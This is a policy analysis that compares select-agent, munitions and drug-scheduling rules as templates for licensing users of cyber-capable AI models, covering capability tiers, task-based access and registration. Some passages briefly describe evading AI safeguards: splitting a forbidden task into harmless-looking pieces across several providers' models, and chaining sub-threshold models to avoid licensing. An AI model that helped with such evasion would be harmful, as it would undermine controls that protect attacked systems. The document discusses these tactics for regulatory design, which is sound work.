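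Laboratories with Tier 1 agents have extra duties under the select agent regulations. They must assess whether each person is suitable before granting access, and keep monitoring that person afterwards. They need an alarm system and at least three physical barriers around the agent, and must enrol staff who have access in an occupational health programme. According to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, the laboratory's incident plan must also cover what happens if the alarm fails and how staff will report suspicious activity to the police. About half of registered institutions worked with agents in this top tier in December 2016.

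The rules also exempt small amounts of toxins, because a small enough quantity cannot hurt many people. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Toxin Guidance* lets a lead researcher hold up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin or 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin without registration. The limits used to be lower, at 100 milligrams for ricin and 0.5 milligrams for botulinum neurotoxin, according to an archived 2008 government page, *Maximum Toxin Amounts Excluded from Regulation*.

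The limit applies to each lead researcher, not to the institution, so ten researchers at one university could each keep 900 milligrams of ricin, nine grams in all, without the university having to register. If one of them gave a colleague another 200 milligrams, the colleague and the university would both break the rules.

The rules cover any amount of DNA or RNA that can produce a listed toxin in its poisonous form, presumably because a laboratory can use a trace of it to make more toxin. Exploits are more like this DNA than like ricin, since anyone with one copy can make as many as they want. A rule that allowed unlicensed users a few exploits a month would therefore control very little.

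### The Munitions List

The US Munitions List has 21 categories, including firearms, military aircraft, warships and military electronics. The list describes types of equipment. A manufacturer normally works out for itself whether its product matches a description, and can ask the State Department for a ruling if it is unsure. Congress has barred courts from reviewing the decision to put an item on the list, so exporters have less protection than drug companies, which can challenge a scheduling rule in court.

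An asterisk on the munitions list marks "significant military equipment", which works as a higher tier. Foreign buyers of this equipment must usually sign a certificate promising not to pass it on. Some entries are defined by measurable performance. One covers missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, thresholds taken from an international agreement on missile exports. This kind of entry is easy to apply because engineers can calculate a missile's range and will mostly agree on the answer.

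### Listing models, capabilities or tasks

A licence for users of cyber-capable AI could attach to named models, to measured capabilities or to kinds of task.

The simplest way to draw up the list is to name models, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A customer can easily tell whether they are using either one. But a list of names goes out of date quickly because each new release would need another entry, and Anthropic's verification programme already covers Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. A list of models also does not distinguish between uses, although the same model can explain a security alert or write an attack on a bank.

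A capability rule would cover any model that reached a set level of skill, whatever its name. Toh and Jain (2026) propose a three-tier system of this kind in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Anyone could use a Tier 1 system, even anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development, with registration, identity and monitoring rules that tighten as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use Tier 3, and the provider would log what they did.

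Toh and Jain score each AI system on four axes:

- **Capability**, estimated from training compute, benchmarks and tests of dangerous abilities, with the dangerous-ability tests counting most at the border between Tiers 2 and 3.
- **Autonomy**, on a scale from 0 (answers direct prompts only) to 4 (can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment). Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3.
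- **Domain consequence**, which is higher for systems specialised for or used in fields such as critical infrastructure, defence or financial markets.
- **Usage and safety**, based on what the developer says the system is for and on evidence that its safeguards work.

Each axis gives a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one decides:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>)

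A system that scores 1, 1, 3 and 1 therefore goes into Tier 3, although its average is 1.5. A developer cannot get a powerful model into a lower tier by calling it educational. Good safety evidence can widen access within a tier but cannot lower the tier. Toh and Jain propose that an independent body certify the tiers, because tiers that developers assign themselves lack outside verification, and thresholds set by statute are slow and coarse.

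Toh and Jain's proposal refers to the capability thresholds in developers' own safety frameworks and does not set a score at which Tier 3 begins, whereas the missile rule sets its threshold at 300 kilometres. Choosing a score would be hard because results depend on how the test is run. In OpenAI's August test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost no advanced attack requests and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed nearly all of them. A regulator would have to decide which version counts. Toh and Jain accept that the science of evaluating models is still young.

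Anthropic's access tiers classify tasks instead. The pathogen rules also do this to a small extent. A laboratory registered for an agent still needs separate approval for certain experiments, such as making the agent drug-resistant where that could make the disease harder to control. According to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, the CDC received 113 requests about possible restricted experiments between 2014 and 2021. It found that 20 were restricted experiments and refused 8 of those.

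*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) applies another version of task sorting to biology, dividing questions that people might ask an AI model into three sets. Models should refuse the most dangerous set for general users, answer the middle set only for verified researchers, and answer the rest for everyone. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 example questions: 249 in the most dangerous set, 149 in the middle and 144 in the last. A separate tag marks questions about select agents, so a company could combine the government's list of organisms with this list of tasks. The specialists varied the wording and sometimes left out the organism's name, to test whether a model recognises dangerous work without obvious keywords.

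Three jobs show how much the choice of unit matters. An online retailer's analyst wants to confirm that a publicly known flaw affects the company's server. A penetration-testing firm needs an exploit for a test its client has authorised. A specialist team has permission to test a system that transfers money between banks.

Suppose that Mythos 5.2 is on the model list. The result of Toh and Jain's method depends on the model, so the method requires two cases. The first is a frontier model that scores 3 on capability. The second is a mid-range model that scores 2, works with human checkpoints and is sold for software development.

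| Job | Model list | Toh and Jain, frontier model | Toh and Jain, mid-range model | Anthropic's tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming a known flaw | Licence needed | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Defense Access |
| Writing an exploit for an authorised test | Licence needed | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Red Team Access |
| Testing an interbank transfer system | Licence needed | Tier 3 | Tier 3 | Specialized Access |

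With a frontier model, Toh and Jain's method treats the retailer's analyst as strictly as the team attacking the banking system. With the mid-range model, it separates the two only because interbank transfers raise the domain score. Even this separation is uncertain, because Toh and Jain score whole systems and do not say whether one authorised test counts as using a system in finance. Only Anthropic's method separates all three jobs whichever of its covered models the customer uses.

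Sorting tasks therefore burdens defenders less, but it makes more work for the provider, which has to see each request and classify it correctly. Anthropic warns approved customers that its safeguards may still block work their tier allows. An attacker can also split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, or take different pieces to different companies' models. Marshall and colleagues call the second tactic "safeguard arbitrage" and want developers to adopt a common minimum standard against it.

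The best design probably combines two of these units, using a capability test to determine which models come under the licensing scheme and a list of tasks to determine what each licence allows. Anthropic's programme is already similar, in that it starts with particular models and then sorts the work. The capability test would matter most for a company that prefers to have no tiers.

### Known dangers and new ones

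Anderson-Samways and Acharya's main criticism of the select agent list is that it covers pathogens already known to be dangerous but largely misses organisms that someone could engineer to be worse. Many biosecurity experts consider these engineered organisms the greater catastrophic risk. Some experiments with listed agents need special approval, but similar work on an unlisted organism can fall outside the programme.

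Replacing the list with predictions of which organisms are dangerous would be difficult. In 2010 a National Research Council committee considered whether regulators could judge an organism by its genetic sequence instead of its name. It concluded that for decades, and possibly more than a century, nobody would be able to predict traits such as virulence with the certainty that regulation requires. The committee also worried that a method for predicting a dangerous organism would help people design one. It suggested attaching a "yellow flag" to worrying sequences, which would serve as a warning but not automatically ban them.

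A list of AI models has the same weakness, and it is worse because developers release new models every few weeks. A list of tasks should last longer, since writing an exploit remains the same kind of work when a better model does it, but it would still miss an attack technique that nobody has described yet. Use of such a technique is less likely to escape control under a capability test, but only if the test happens to measure the relevant skill.

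Lists make enforcement easier. An inspector with a checklist needs less technical knowledge, and a laboratory can see what the inspector will ask for. In a 2009 survey of American biodefence researchers, 41 percent preferred the select agent programme's clear rules to a more flexible federal safety handbook. Anderson-Samways and Acharya treat the figure cautiously because they could not find out what the other 59 percent thought. A former official told them that some managers also feared their agency could be liable if inspectors assessed the risk themselves and got it wrong.

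The list can be less clear than it looks, because it names species and biologists do not always agree where one species ends and another begins. By 2016, this kind of confusion had led to the destruction of microbe collections in 13 documented cases. Checklists also let laboratories prepare for the inspector. In a study of about 2,250 violations, unannounced inspections uncovered more of the high-risk ones than scheduled visits did. A developer could likewise train a model to pass a published test, so Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest keeping some AI tests private. Applicants would then lose some of the clarity that makes a list attractive.

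Canada combines a list with risk assessment. A laboratory needs a licence for controlled activities with human pathogens and toxins, and a research laboratory must also submit a plan for managing the risks, including those from engineered organisms. Staff must tell the licence holder and the laboratory's biological safety officer about work that could make a human pathogen more virulent or easier to spread. Canada also keeps a list of especially dangerous agents with stricter rules, but work with them makes up only 0.2 percent of regulated laboratory work.

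A Canadian-style cyber licence would list the tasks that always need approval and require each licensed firm to assess anything new. For example, a testing firm that discovered an unlisted way to disable backup systems would have to report it to a named officer before asking a model to develop it further. Anthropic's top tier already leaves some room for such judgement, because it covers "the highest-severity techniques" without listing them.

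Anderson-Samways and Acharya think Canada's system handles new dangers better than the American one. They base this mainly on how much the Canadian system covers, and they also cite an article in *Science* and the weak impression of one interviewee who had never worked in Canada. They don't compare accidents or thefts in the two countries.

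## Adding new items quickly: emergency scheduling and analogue laws

Drug makers can change a molecule faster than a regulator can list the result. Carfentanil, which has only six more atoms than fentanyl, is about 100 times as potent. According to *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a study by Congress's audit office, GAO, the DEA identified 26 new fentanyl analogues (drugs with a structure related to fentanyl's) between the start of 2016 and January 2018, or about one a month. DEA officials told GAO that listing a single analogue typically took over a year, even by emergency order, and that more appeared in the meantime.

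A licensing scheme based on a list of AI models would fall behind in the same way. American drug law has tried three remedies: listing a drug temporarily, treating close copies of listed drugs as if they were listed, and listing a whole family of molecules at once.

### Temporary scheduling

Section 811(h) of the U.S. Code's drug title lets the DEA put a substance in Schedule I without waiting for a health department evaluation. The DEA must find this necessary "to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". It has to consider only three of the usual eight factors: the history and current pattern of abuse, the extent and seriousness of the abuse, and the risk to public health. The process has four steps:

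1. The DEA publishes its intention and its grounds in the Federal Register, and notifies the health department, HHS.
2. It waits at least 30 days and considers any comments from HHS, which do not bind it.
3. It issues the order, which lasts two years.
4. If it has begun the process for permanent scheduling, it can extend the order by up to a year.

Until 2012, a temporary scheduling order could last one year, with an extension of up to six months. Nobody can ask a court to review the order directly, although the Supreme Court accepted in *Touby v. United States* (1991) that a defendant can challenge it in a criminal trial.

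In practice the DEA often takes longer than 30 days. On June 26, 2025, it gave notice that it would list seven nitazenes, synthetic opioids that can be at least as potent as fentanyl. The DEA (2025) issued the order on October 15, nearly four months later. The DEA (2026) shows entries for the opioid O-desmethyltramadol on June 24 and August 12, which are probably the notice and the order, so it apparently moved faster in that case.

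Gathering the evidence can take longer than the legal steps. DEA officials told GAO that harm is hard to document when laboratories cannot yet detect a drug or few studies of it exist. In a separate review of forensic laboratories, GAO found that police do not always share current information about emerging drugs with hospitals and medical examiners.

The DEA (2026) described its emergency listing of bromazolam, a sedative related to Valium, as a step to "get ahead of a rapidly evolving threat". But the three factors mostly concern abuse that has already happened. Nitazenes reached the recreational market in 2019 (DEA, 2026), and the DEA was still adding them in small batches six years later.

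### The 1986 analogue law

The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 lets prosecutors act before the DEA has listed a drug. It treats an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if the substance passes these tests:

- **Structure:** its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a Schedule I or II drug.
- **Effect:** its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to such a drug's or greater, or the seller claims or intends that it is.
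- **Use:** someone intends it for human consumption.

The last test does not cover a chemist who studies the substance in a test tube. It also prompted sellers to label their products "not for human consumption". Stephen McFadden often used this label on the "bath salts" he supplied to a video shop in Charlottesville, Virginia, according to the Supreme Court opinion published by FindLaw. These powders had effects like those of cocaine or methamphetamine.

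A jury convicted McFadden on nine counts after the trial judge told jurors that guilt required knowingly distributing a substance with such effects and intending people to consume it. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also prove the defendant knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They can do this by showing either that he knew the substance was controlled, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the 1986 Act. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the faulty instruction had affected the verdict.

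Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but doubted that knowing a drug's identity should be enough. He asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is a controlled drug. (It is hydrocodone.)

McFadden also argued that the law would be unconstitutionally vague unless the Court read it his way. The Court answered that the law was clear about what a defendant must know, and that a knowledge requirement reduces vagueness in any case. The knowledge requirement protects people who do not know what they are selling, but it does not define how similar two molecules must be to count as "substantially similar".

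Juries have to decide whether a substance is an analogue after hearing chemists and pharmacologists from both sides. Testing the drugs on people would be unethical, so the experts infer the effects from other evidence. Federal prosecutors told GAO that the same substance counted as an analogue in two cases but not in a third. The Congressional Research Service (2024) points out that some synthetic drugs fall outside the definition because their effects are unpredictable or resemble those of several kinds of drug.

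JURIST's *Supreme Court rules prosecutors must prove dealers knew synthetic drugs were illegal* (2015) predicted that the *McFadden* ruling could make convictions harder. Some prosecutors told GAO that they avoid the analogue law when they can and bring charges for a listed drug instead. In fiscal year 2019, at least 143 of 194 federal fentanyl-analogue cases also involved a Schedule I drug. Dealers often sell mixtures, so this figure alone does not show how often prosecutors had to choose between the two types of charge.

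### Listing a whole class

In February 2018 the DEA used its emergency power to schedule a family of molecules defined by their structure. The order covered any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of structural change, unless it was already on a schedule. The changes include replacing one of fentanyl's outer rings with a different ring and attaching certain small groups of atoms to its central ring. The family includes thousands of chemicals, and chemists may not have made many of them yet.

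DEA officials said they chose a definition based on chemical structure so that everyone could tell whether a new substance was illegal before anyone had tested it. HHS officials pointed out that a definition that also considered the drug's action in the body would catch fewer harmless substances. Congress had used both criteria in 2012, when it listed synthetic cannabinoids by their structure and their activity at the brain's cannabinoid receptor.

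Both sides had evidence. By March 2021, HHS had studied 15 substances in the fentanyl class and found that all 15 had a high potential for abuse. But the DEA had picked them from drugs that police had already seized, so the result is weak evidence about the thousands of others. In 1985 the DEA had listed two fentanyl analogues largely because of their structure, then removed them a year later because they lacked abuse potential. Of 31 analogues that the DEA has listed by name and that would otherwise fit the class, five, including the surgical painkiller remifentanil, are in Schedule II because doctors use them.

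HHS doubted that it could evaluate a class this large, and without that evaluation the DEA could not make the order permanent. Congress extended the order several times before its *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) became law in July 2025. The act permanently puts the class in Schedule I. The Attorney General may publish a list of the class's members, but a substance that fits the definition is illegal even if it is not listed.

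The Act also makes research on Schedule I drugs easier:

- A scientist who already has a Schedule I or II research registration can start work on another Schedule I drug 30 days after notifying the DEA, if certain federal departments run or fund the research or it is part of an approved drug investigation.
- For similar work by a scientist without a registration, the DEA has 45 days from a complete notice to register the applicant or begin proceedings to refuse.
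- Colleagues at the same institution can work under one scientist's registration, and that scientist answers for what they do.
- If the government puts a drug in Schedule I while a scientist with a Schedule I registration is studying it, the scientist has 90 days to apply for permission and can continue in the meantime.

The last rule would be useful for AI. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, defenders lost both models overnight. Under a similar rule, a licensed security firm could have kept using them while the government considered its application.

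The HALT Fentanyl Act has no quick way to remove harmless substances from the class it controls, although several earlier bills had proposed one. Some critics also think the class is defined too narrowly, because it misses dangerous opioids unrelated to fentanyl, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025).

### What happened to fentanyl analogues after 2018

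In 2016 and 2017, police laboratories reported 7,058 samples of fentanyl analogues that had no individual listing. In 2018 and 2019 they reported 5,852, a fall of about 17 percent, if the count includes 11 analogues that the DEA had listed by name shortly before the class order. Those 11 accounted for 5,065 of the later reports. Excluding them leaves 787 reports, a fall of 89 percent that mostly reflects the change in listing.

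There is better evidence that the order discouraged new recipes. The DEA identified 12 new analogues in the two and a half years after the order, compared with 26 in the two years or so before it. The new ones were also much rarer, since laboratories had reported one earlier analogue, acryl fentanyl, more than four times as often as all 12 combined.

China announced its own class-wide ban from May 2019, so the American order may not account for all of the change. GAO did not try to separate the causes. US border officers made 352 seizures of fentanyl and its analogues arriving from China in fiscal year 2018 and only 10 in the first ten months of fiscal year 2020. Over the same period, seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669.

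Prosecutors rarely needed the class rule, and had used it in eight cases by December 2020. Ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal, was a much larger problem. Federal fentanyl trafficking cases rose from 895 in fiscal year 2019 to 3,639 in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)*. The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank that opposed making the order permanent, argued that the order had reduced neither deaths from synthetic opioids nor trafficking in the analogues. The claim about trafficking goes too far, given the fall in new analogues, but GAO's figures do not show that the order saved lives.

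Nitazenes are outside the fentanyl class because they have a different basic structure. The DEA traces them to pharmaceutical research in the 1950s, so drug makers did not have to invent a new family. Nitazenes appeared on the street a year after the American order and in the same year as China's ban. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that some suppliers switched to a family the bans did not cover. A Senate bill would list nitazenes as a class too.

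### Britain's ban on psychoactive effects

Britain has listed fentanyl analogues by chemical structure since 1986, and the DEA based its own definition on the British one. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 goes much further, banning the production, supply and import of almost anything that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The ban is so broad that Parliament had to exempt alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, ordinary food and medicines. Simple possession is an offence only in prison.

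A chemist cannot get round this law by changing the molecule, because any version that still works as a drug is illegal to sell. A 2018 Home Office review found that shops had largely stopped selling "legal highs" openly, but street dealers had taken over part of the trade. Courts had to decide whether nitrous oxide (laughing gas) counted as an exempt medicine when people bought it to get high.

The British approach is a poor template for regulating cyber-capable AI. A law that covered any model able to help with an attack would include nearly every coding assistant, so the exemptions would largely determine which models were restricted.

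### A new model under each rule

Suppose a law requires a licence to use Mythos 5. On March 1 another company releases a hosted model that writes exploits equally well.

If the regulator copied section 811(h) and gave notice on the day of release, it could restrict the model on March 31. By then an attacker could have used the model for a month and kept every exploit it wrote. The regulator would also have little evidence of abuse on the first day. A temporary hold on an AI model would therefore need much shorter notice, and the regulator would need to be able to rely on tests done before release.

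A temporary order restricting an AI model would also need to end sooner than one for a drug. Two years is a reasonable time to study a drug, but AI models change faster. Anthropic has gone from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 since June. The Commerce Department's controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Writing for the Center for American Progress, Conner says he wants Congress to consider a clear temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Section 811(h) meets only the disclosure condition, because it requires the DEA to publish its reasons but rules out direct court review.

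During a hold, the regulator could limit a new model to holders of the highest licence until testing is complete, rather than block access for everyone. OpenAI already does something similar by contract, relaxing the safeguards on its newest general models only for Daybreak Red customers.

**Similar capability.** A law modelled on the 1986 Act would cover the new model from March 1, since it is "substantially similar" to Mythos 5 at writing exploits. But its maker might dispute that, and a court would then have to choose between two sets of test results. *McFadden* raises a further problem, because a penetration tester who rents the model has no practical way to compare it with Mythos 5 and may not know that it requires a licence. The duty to check should fall on the provider, which can test the model and controls who logs in.

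The "human consumption" test does not carry over well to cyber-capable AI. Its nearest equivalent would be an intention to attack computers without permission. A law limited to people with that intention would mostly add a penalty to conduct that is already a crime, and it would not license anyone.

The law could instead use a test score, covering every model that completes, say, 60 percent of a standard set of exploit-writing tasks. The company could run the test before release and would know on March 1 whether its customers needed licences. As with the fentanyl class, the rule would apply even if the regulator had not yet listed the model. This is the most practical of the three for licensing users, because they would know their obligations in advance.

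### Where the comparison with molecules fails

Carfentanil has the same structure whoever buys it, and two competent laboratories that analyse the same powder will normally agree on which molecule it contains. An AI model's abilities depend much more on how people use it. A model that fails to write an exploit in a chat window may succeed if it can run code, use a debugger and try a hundred times. The 60 percent rule might therefore miss a model that scored 50 percent without tools but would score 70 percent with them.

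Developers and outside testers can also honestly disagree about a score because they use different prompts or allow different amounts of computing time. A law would have to specify the tools, number of attempts and computing time allowed, along with the pass mark. It would also have to require a new test when the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools. Even then, a skilled user might get better results from the model than the official testers did.

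The DEA avoided some of these problems by defining the fentanyl class by chemical structure. The closest equivalent for AI is probably the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can calculate before testing the model. But this is a weak guide to hacking ability, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, and a small model trained for security work may write better exploits than a larger general one.

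Nitazenes suggest how people might get round a score. Attackers could connect several models that each fall just below the threshold and have them check one another's work. No single model would need a licence, though the combination might be as capable as a model that needed one.

The federal government's definition of "covered frontier models" has no fixed threshold. The Center for American Progress describes them as models that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". Such a definition does not need updating whenever a better model appears, but it tracks the newest models instead of the most dangerous ones. By this description, a model that could hack into a bank in June might no longer be covered in December because newer models had overtaken it.

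A rule for licensing users would work better if regulators compared new models with a fixed reference point, such as Mythos 5's score on a particular test under stated conditions. They could then raise the threshold as defences improve.

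## Registering institutions or credentialing individuals

Once a regulator has decided which models or tasks need a licence, it must then decide who will hold the licence. For prescription drugs, the DEA registers the individual doctor. FSAP registers the laboratory and has the FBI check each scientist. Under ITAR, the State Department registers the company and mostly leaves it to supervise its own employees.

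### Doctors and their state licences

A doctor who wants to prescribe controlled drugs applies to the DEA online. A registration specialist confirms the address, reads the answers about criminal history and past discipline, and looks up the doctor's licence on the state board's website. The specialist also searches DEA records and two commercial databases, and must refer anything worrying to a diversion investigator, who looks into leaks from the lawful drug supply. If nothing turns up, the specialist approves the application, usually without a supervisor's review. The registration lasts three years.

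The DEA leaves it to the states to judge whether an applicant is a competent doctor, because federal law lets practitioners register only if their state allows them to prescribe. A state medical board checks a doctor's training and examination results, investigates complaints and can suspend the licence. When the state licence ends, the DEA can revoke the federal registration. In November 2025 the DEA proposed revoking the registration of a nurse practitioner in Maine. The revocation took effect the following July because her state nursing licence had expired, according to PRIA's summary of the order, *Maine Nurse Practitioner Loses DEA Registration Rights*.

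Individual registrations can have tiers too. DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), in force from January 2027, lets qualified practitioners register to prescribe Schedule III to V drugs remotely to patients they have never examined in person. Only certain specialists, such as psychiatrists and hospice doctors, can register to prescribe Schedule II drugs this way. The DEA again relies on a profession's own judgement, this time about who counts as a specialist.

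### What the DEA's checks miss

For GAO's *Controlled Substances* (2016), Congress's auditors compared about 1.4 million individual registrations from March 2014 with death, prison and licensing records. They found 764 potentially ineligible people, who were reported dead, had no state authority to handle controlled drugs, or were in prison for drug felonies. Another 100 raised the risk of diversion for other reasons, such as an outstanding warrant. Together they were about one registrant in 1,600. The auditors may have missed some, because they could not match people reliably without valid Social Security numbers, and 11,740 of the numbers on file failed validation.

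At that time the DEA relied on the doctor or the state to report the loss of a state licence, and had no routine way to learn of it otherwise. GAO later closed all five of its recommendations as implemented, although some of the fixes were partial. In December 2020 the DEA began loading records from the Federation of State Medical Boards into its own database. These records cover medical doctors, osteopathic doctors and some physician assistants, but not dentists, pharmacists or vets.

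The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found in its July 2026 audit that the DEA still checked very little after the first application. The DEA received over 2.1 million applications and renewals in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. Its computer system approved about 1.5 million of the renewals without review by a specialist or investigator. Officials could not find any risk assessment done before the DEA adopted this method.

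The DEA objected to the term "auto-approved" because practitioners have to complete a six-part form that ends with a warning about the law. The auditors replied that they had taken the term from the DEA's own documents. The form and the warning may discourage lying, but the DEA cannot tell from them whether an answer is true.

Specialists handled the remaining 672,000 or so applications. The DEA had 81 specialists in July 2025, against a ceiling of 100. At that staffing level, each would have processed about 2,800 applications a year, or 11 every working day, while also training registrants and answering their questions.

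The auditors checked 300 active practitioners, 30 from each of ten states. Three had expired state licences. Eight had arrests and periods of medical probation on their state records. The rules required DEA staff to refer all eight for further review, but they had referred only two. The DEA looked at the other six in February 2026 and found no adverse actions over their handling of controlled drugs. The auditors picked the sample by judgement, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.9 million practitioners have similar problems. It does show that specialists sometimes miss, or fail to pass on, information on a public website.

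Training rules are weaker still. Since 2023 most practitioners have had to complete eight hours of training on treating addiction. They tick a box on the form to confirm this, and all 14 specialists the auditors interviewed said the DEA does not ask for a certificate. The agency would discover a false answer only if an investigator happened to look into that practitioner.

The DEA is unlikely to investigate any given practitioner. It had fewer than 700 diversion investigators in April 2025, so each would have had more than 2,700 practitioners to watch, along with pharmacies, distributors and manufacturers. Officials said the DEA had left medical practitioners out of its routine investigations because it lacked staff. It has since added some practitioners to its plan for fiscal year 2026, but did not explain to the auditors how it chose the number.

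### Laboratories, responsible officials and the FBI check

A laboratory applies to the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) with a list of the agents it wants, the people who will handle them, the rooms they will use and the work they will do. Inspectors visit before FSAP issues a certificate, and the certificate covers only the work it describes. In 2024 FSAP approved 960 changes that needed its review, and 551 of them altered a project's objectives or supporting documents.

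New applicants can wait years. FSAP had 15 new applications to consider in 2024, 12 of which had arrived in earlier years, including two from 2019. It approved seven. Applicants presumably cause some of the delay themselves, since a laboratory has to be ready for inspection, but a security firm could not plan around a wait like that.

Each laboratory must name a responsible official. Under section 73.9 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, this person must pass the FBI check, know the rules and have the authority to act for the institution. The official must also have a physical presence at the site and have every registered room inspected at least once a year. This gives FSAP a named person to hold to account, and the laboratory must tell FSAP when that person changes. FSAP approved 46 such changes in 2024.

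The FBI check, called a security risk assessment, is an electronic search of records for disqualifying grounds that Congress set out in section 175b of Title 18. These include felony charges or convictions, illegal drug use, unlawful presence in the country, a dishonourable discharge and, for most foreigners, citizenship of a country on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. An approval lasts three years.

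FSAP granted 4,210 approvals in 2024, including renewals, and barred 18 people. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had been convicted of crimes punishable by more than a year in prison, and three used drugs illegally. One was under indictment, and one had a formal finding of mental incapacity. Four appealed, and all lost.

Fixed grounds make the outcome predictable and limit favouritism by officials, but a scientist with a clean record and a plan to cause harm would pass. The 2010 order that created Tier 1, reproduced in the U.S. Code, also asked an expert panel how to ensure that people with access to those agents are reliable. Suitability reviews at Tier 1 laboratories partly meet this need, because an employer can notice changes in a person that an outside agency would rarely see.

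### Comparing the two agencies' figures

| | DEA medical practitioners | FSAP in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds permission | Over 1.9 million practitioners | 230 institutions and 8,902 people |
| Routine visits | None in the plan the auditors examined; some in fiscal year 2026 | 196 inspections, or 0.85 per institution |
| Supervision | More than 2,700 practitioners per investigator | About 45 approved people per inspection |
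| Renewal | Every three years, mostly automatic | Every three years, with a new FBI check |
| Ineligible people found | 764 of 1.4 million already registered (2014) | 18 barred, or one for every 234 approvals |

The DEA would have to make about 1.6 million visits a year, or more than 2,300 per investigator, to visit each practitioner as often as FSAP visits each institution. But an FSAP inspector can review the work of dozens of people in one visit. If the DEA could cover 45 practitioners per visit, it would need about 42,000 visits, or 60 per investigator. Supervision takes much less work when the people supervised share a building and an employer, which is a strong practical argument for licensing institutions.

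FSAP counted people it turned away, whereas GAO looked for registration holders who perhaps should not have had one, so the figures do not show which agency lets fewer dangerous people through. FSAP's low number could mean that few unsuitable people apply, that laboratories screen them out first, or that the grounds for denial are too narrow to catch them. The table also does not show how many inspections each laboratory has in a typical year, because some visits were to new applicants and some institutions may have had several.

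The three expired licences in the 2026 sample also do not show that the DEA's checks have got worse since GAO found about one potentially ineligible person in 1,800, because the sample is too small and was not meant to represent the whole register.

### The arms company's empowered official

A missile company authorises at least one "empowered official" in writing to sign its export licence applications to the State Department, which does not license each of the company's engineers. Section 120.67 of ITAR requires this official to be a US citizen, permanent resident or other protected person, to work directly for the company in a policy or management job, and to understand export law and its penalties. The official may investigate any proposed export, check that it is legal, and refuse to sign without punishment from the company.

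If the export needs a licence, an empowered official can stop the shipment by refusing to sign. But a company can appoint several empowered officials, and a manager could take the papers to a more obliging one. Still, the rule gives an employee a legal basis for refusing a profitable sale.

A penetration-testing firm could appoint someone like an arms exporter's empowered official, who would confirm before each test that the target's owner had agreed to it and could refuse to let the team use a restricted model. Anthropic already asks an in-house red team to name its lead and to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. At a testing firm, an officer signs off on client work, but Anthropic's guide does not require the firm to protect that officer from retaliation, so the officer has less independence than an empowered official.

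### Refusal, suspension and appeal

According to its *Administrative Actions* page, the DEA can revoke a registration on any of five grounds: a materially false application, a drug-related felony, loss of state authority, exclusion from Medicare or a state health programme, and conduct that makes the registration inconsistent with the public interest. The last ground can cover careless prescribing as well as crime.

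The process starts with an order to show cause, in which the DEA proposes to refuse or revoke a registration and gives its reasons. Under the statute in Justia's *2018 US Code*, the order must cite the laws at issue and give the doctor at least 30 days before having to appear. The doctor can also offer a plan to correct the problem. If the doctor asks for a hearing, an administrative law judge, who works for the agency but must be impartial, hears evidence and recommends a decision. According to the DEA's *Administrative Law Judges* page, the head of the agency then decides and publishes the result. A doctor who loses can go to a federal appeals court.

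People can lose these rights by missing a deadline. On November 26, 2024, one respondent asked for a hearing but did not file a written answer by the December 6 deadline. Three days later, DEA lawyers moved to end the proceedings. In a separate order, the DEA refused an application by default after alleging that the applicant had issued three prescriptions without a registration.

The DEA published 38 decisions on registrations between June 10 and October 9, 2026. It withdrew one, about a dentist, two months after issuing it, along with the order to show cause. That is very few formal decisions for about 2.2 million registrants. This could mean that most doctors follow the rules, that many give up their registrations before a decision, or that investigators seldom find those who break the rules.

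The DEA can suspend a registration immediately if it finds that the registrant's failure to follow the rules creates a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat of death, serious injury or drug abuse. A suspended doctor has to stop prescribing controlled drugs before any hearing. DEA's *John Bender, M.D.; Decision and Order* (2026) came out in February 2026, 16 months after the agency suspended the Colorado doctor it concerns. Delays were similar in 2012, when the DEA took an average of 459 days to reach a final decision after an immediate suspension, although its own goal was 180.

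For part of 2025 the DEA had nobody to hold the hearings. It had three administrative law judges in January, and the last one retired on August 1 after postponing every pending case indefinitely. Gilbert, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Effective August 1, DEA Will Have No Administrative Law Judges*, warned that suspended doctors might not get relief for some time. By June 2026 the agency was holding at least one hearing again, on marijuana, according to its *Preliminary Order* (2026). A licensing law for AI would need to fund judges as well as create a right to a hearing.

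FSAP's procedure is simpler. A laboratory with serious problems can agree to a corrective action plan, under which the programme gives technical help and monitors progress. If it declines, it must fix the problems within 30 days or risk losing its registration. FSAP can also suspend one part of an institution and let the rest keep working. It did not suspend or revoke any registrations in 2024. Institutions have 30 days to appeal in writing and individuals have 180, but appeals go to the same department and involve no trial-like hearing.

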